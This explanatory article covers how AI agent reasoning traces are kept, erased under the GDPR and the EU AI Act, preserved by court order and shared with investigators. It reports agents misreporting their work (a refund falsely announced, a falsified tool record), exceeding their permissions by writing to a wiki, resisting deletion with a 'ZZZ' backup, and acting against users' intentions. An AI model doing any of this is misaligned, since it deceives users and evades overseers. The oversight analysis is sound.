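Both companies limit where this encrypted text works. OpenAI removes it if the customer switches to another model family, a less capable model or another organisation. It describes this as a safeguard against distillation (training one model on another's output). From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes reasoning that follows an edited message. Anthropic has introduced a similar check, which can make the whole request fail. Several of its recent models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer if a user asks.

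As a partial substitute for the reasoning, some of Anthropic's recent models write "progress updates" between tool calls. These are short notes for a person watching the agent about what it has found and will do next. Customers can ask for summaries of these notes while the reasoning stays hidden. In the case of the missing report, a note such as "The total is 250. Writing report.txt next" would give an analyst the plan that the tool calls lack. But Anthropic warns that the models write fewer updates in long chains of tool calls, where an analyst needs them most.

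### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any trace that contains information about an identifiable person. Article 5 lets an organisation keep such data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, but sets no specific time limit. Looking for recurring failures can be a legitimate purpose, but the organisation must still be able to explain why it needs the identifying details and why it must keep them that long.

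Article 5 permits longer storage for scientific research, with safeguards. The regulation's recitals interpret research broadly enough to include privately funded work, but routine debugging probably doesn't qualify.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for instance when an organisation no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. Under Article 12, the organisation has a month to tell them what it has done, and can extend this by two months for complex requests. It may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or if another law requires it to keep the data.

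The EU's AI Act may be such a law. Its Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people detect risks and monitor the system. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the system. An ordinary coding agent would usually not be high-risk.

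The EU AI Act's first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the change took effect in July 2026.

These articles don't mention reasoning text, so whether it counts as a required log is unsettled. They require a record of events relevant to identifying risks, and an agent's written plan to get around a restriction could be the earliest sign of one. But "event" more naturally means an input, a tool call or a decision, and a system with no written reasoning could still comply. Article 13 also requires providers to explain, where relevant, how users of the system can collect, store and interpret its logs. Users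 can't interpret an encrypted block of reasoning, so either the block isn't a log in this sense or the provider has to supply something readable with it.

An organisation that will have to comply should probably keep the tool calls, results, visible messages and any reasoning summaries itself, because a provider's 30-day log would be deleted five months too early.

Each law also makes an exception for the other. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure when another law obliges it to keep the data, and the AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. If someone asks a company to erase a four-month-old log, lawyers could argue for erasing it or for keeping it. Replacing the person's details with a placeholder may satisfy both laws, if the log remains useful without them.

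### The 2025 preservation order

On May 13, 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

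The order applied to consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers. It didn't affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs from them to preserve.

The parties agreed to end the arrangement, and in October the court released OpenAI from preserving new logs from September 26 onwards, except those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Wang later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order too, in January 2026.

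Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but a court can order a company to keep data it promised to delete. The same is true of reasoning traces, so the surest way to keep a customer's name out of a lawsuit is not to store it.

### One deletion request

Suppose an online shop in Spain uses an agent to handle refunds. In one run, the agent told a customer, Ana Ruiz, that it had refunded her order when it hadn't. An analyst clustered this run with 39 similar ones and used Ruiz's trace as an example in a rubric. Ruiz now asks the shop to erase her data. Tax law may require the shop to keep her invoice, but the shop has no such reason to keep her name in the trace.

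| Where her data is | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| The trace | Replace her details with placeholders, or delete the trace |
| Encrypted reasoning | Delete it, because the shop can't read or edit it |
| The provider's stored session, backups and analysis tools | Delete or redact each copy, and notify anyone who received one |
| Vectors of the passages about her | Delete them and embed the redacted text instead |
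| The cluster label "Never refunded Ana Ruiz" | Change it to "Announced a refund but never issued it" |
| The example in the rubric | Replace it with an invented one |
| Training data made from the trace | Remove or redact it |

Finding every passage about her is harder than it looks in the table. An exact-word search for her name, email address and order number is a good start, but it would miss any passage where the agent only called her "the customer in Seville who returned the boots". A search by meaning might find that passage, and so might a person reading the whole trace.

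Editing can also interfere with a session that is still in use, though this doesn't matter for a finished run. If the shop uses one of Anthropic's recent models and replaces Ruiz's name in an early message, all the later encrypted reasoning fails Anthropic's check. The agent then has to continue without that reasoning or start again.

The shop can't keep the vectors just because it has deleted the text, since an attacker may be able to reconstruct her name from them. It should also delete old cluster centres. If **m** was the average of all 40 vectors and **m′** is the average of the 39 that remain, anyone with both can calculate the deleted vector exactly:

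**x** = 40**m** − 39**m′**

This works because 40**m** is the sum of all the vectors and 39**m′** is the sum without hers. The calculation fails if the redacted trace goes back into the cluster with a new vector, or if other members change at the same time.

Removing a trace from the training data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If a model can still produce a person's details, its developer may have to retrain it. Fine-tuning only on redacted traces makes this much less likely.

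Deletion also takes time. Suppose Ruiz sends her request on March 1, and the shop deletes a stored conversation from Anthropic's service on March 20. Anthropic removes deleted conversations from its back-end storage within 30 days, so a copy could remain until April 19, after the shop's reply is due. If Anthropic's classifiers had flagged the conversation, Anthropic could keep the copy for up to two years.

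Redaction removes almost nothing the shop needs to fix the problem. The analyst can still see that the agent promised a refund but never made the call to issue it, and can report that this happened in 40 runs.

### Raw reasoning in the Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI let the outside researchers read the raw reasoning on its premises. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 raw snippets, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

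A paraphrase loses the agent's own wording, which search and clustering depend on. One paraphrase has "[Excitement]" in place of whatever the agent exclaimed when a falsified tool record worked. Where the researchers weren't sure what a snippet meant, they put their interpretation in angle brackets, so readers can see which parts are uncertain but can't check them against the original.

OpenAI could also redact any other non-public information. The researchers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they added a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. This is a useful safeguard, because a company can't easily hide an important omission without the researchers' cooperation.

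The researchers took no payment apart from the API credits. But they acknowledge knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to get into the next inquiry isn't fully independent.

### A public archive without the reasoning

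A separate group of researchers, who had no access at all, published about 18,000 posts that agents had written on an obscure German-language wiki in May and June 2026. The agents were very probably OpenAI's, and they used the wiki to share answers during a timed web-research task, although they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. The published posts include deleted pages that the researchers reconstructed from the wiki's edit history.

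The researchers tried to redact all personal data and left out posts by ordinary users. Anyone can download the archive, search it and dispute the researchers' interpretation, which isn't possible with the Hugging Face traces. But if the researchers missed a name, nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

The archive exists only because of the wiki's settings. One site saves every edit longer than 64 characters and another has a threshold of 100, so a few deleted pages cannot be recovered. When an administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

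The posts are good evidence of what the agents told each other, but the archive contains none of their private reasoning. The researchers can't tell whether the task was part of training or a test, and they say the reasoning would be much better evidence of the agents' motives. For the "ZZZ" page, it might show whether the agent ever considered that it wasn't supposed to write to the wiki.

### Secrecy and the case for access

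OpenAI withholds raw reasoning to prevent distillation, and Anthropic says that showing summaries instead prevents misuse. OpenAI does give developers the raw reasoning of its open-weight gpt-oss models for analysis and safety research. In its guide to those models, it advises developers not to show this text to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal a developer's private instructions.

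The risk of distillation is a good reason not to send every customer millions of tokens of reasoning. It doesn't explain the limit of thirty snippets very well, since seventy more wouldn't be enough to train a competitive model. OpenAI may have been more worried about what the text reveals about its training methods. These concerns weigh against publication or general access, but they don't rule out letting a few investigators read the text in confidence, as OpenAI itself did.

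METR argued for broader access shortly before the inquiry began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead inquiries into the worst cases, or at least to review them in depth. The Hugging Face inquiry met only some of its requests:

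| METR's request | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Complete traces or environments | About 1,300 traces, nearly complete by the last visit |
| Running all the models involved | No access to the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered the researchers' questions |
| Using model readers to search the training data | The origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

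METR carries out such inquiries, so it has an interest in the recommendation. But its argument is strong, because only the developer has the raw reasoning and the training data, and outsiders can't check the developer's explanation without them. Searching the training data would show how often similar incidents had occurred there. METR also suggests removing parts of the data and measuring how the model's behaviour changes, which would test a suspected cause directly. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so a company would have to suspend its deletion schedule as soon as it discovered the incident.
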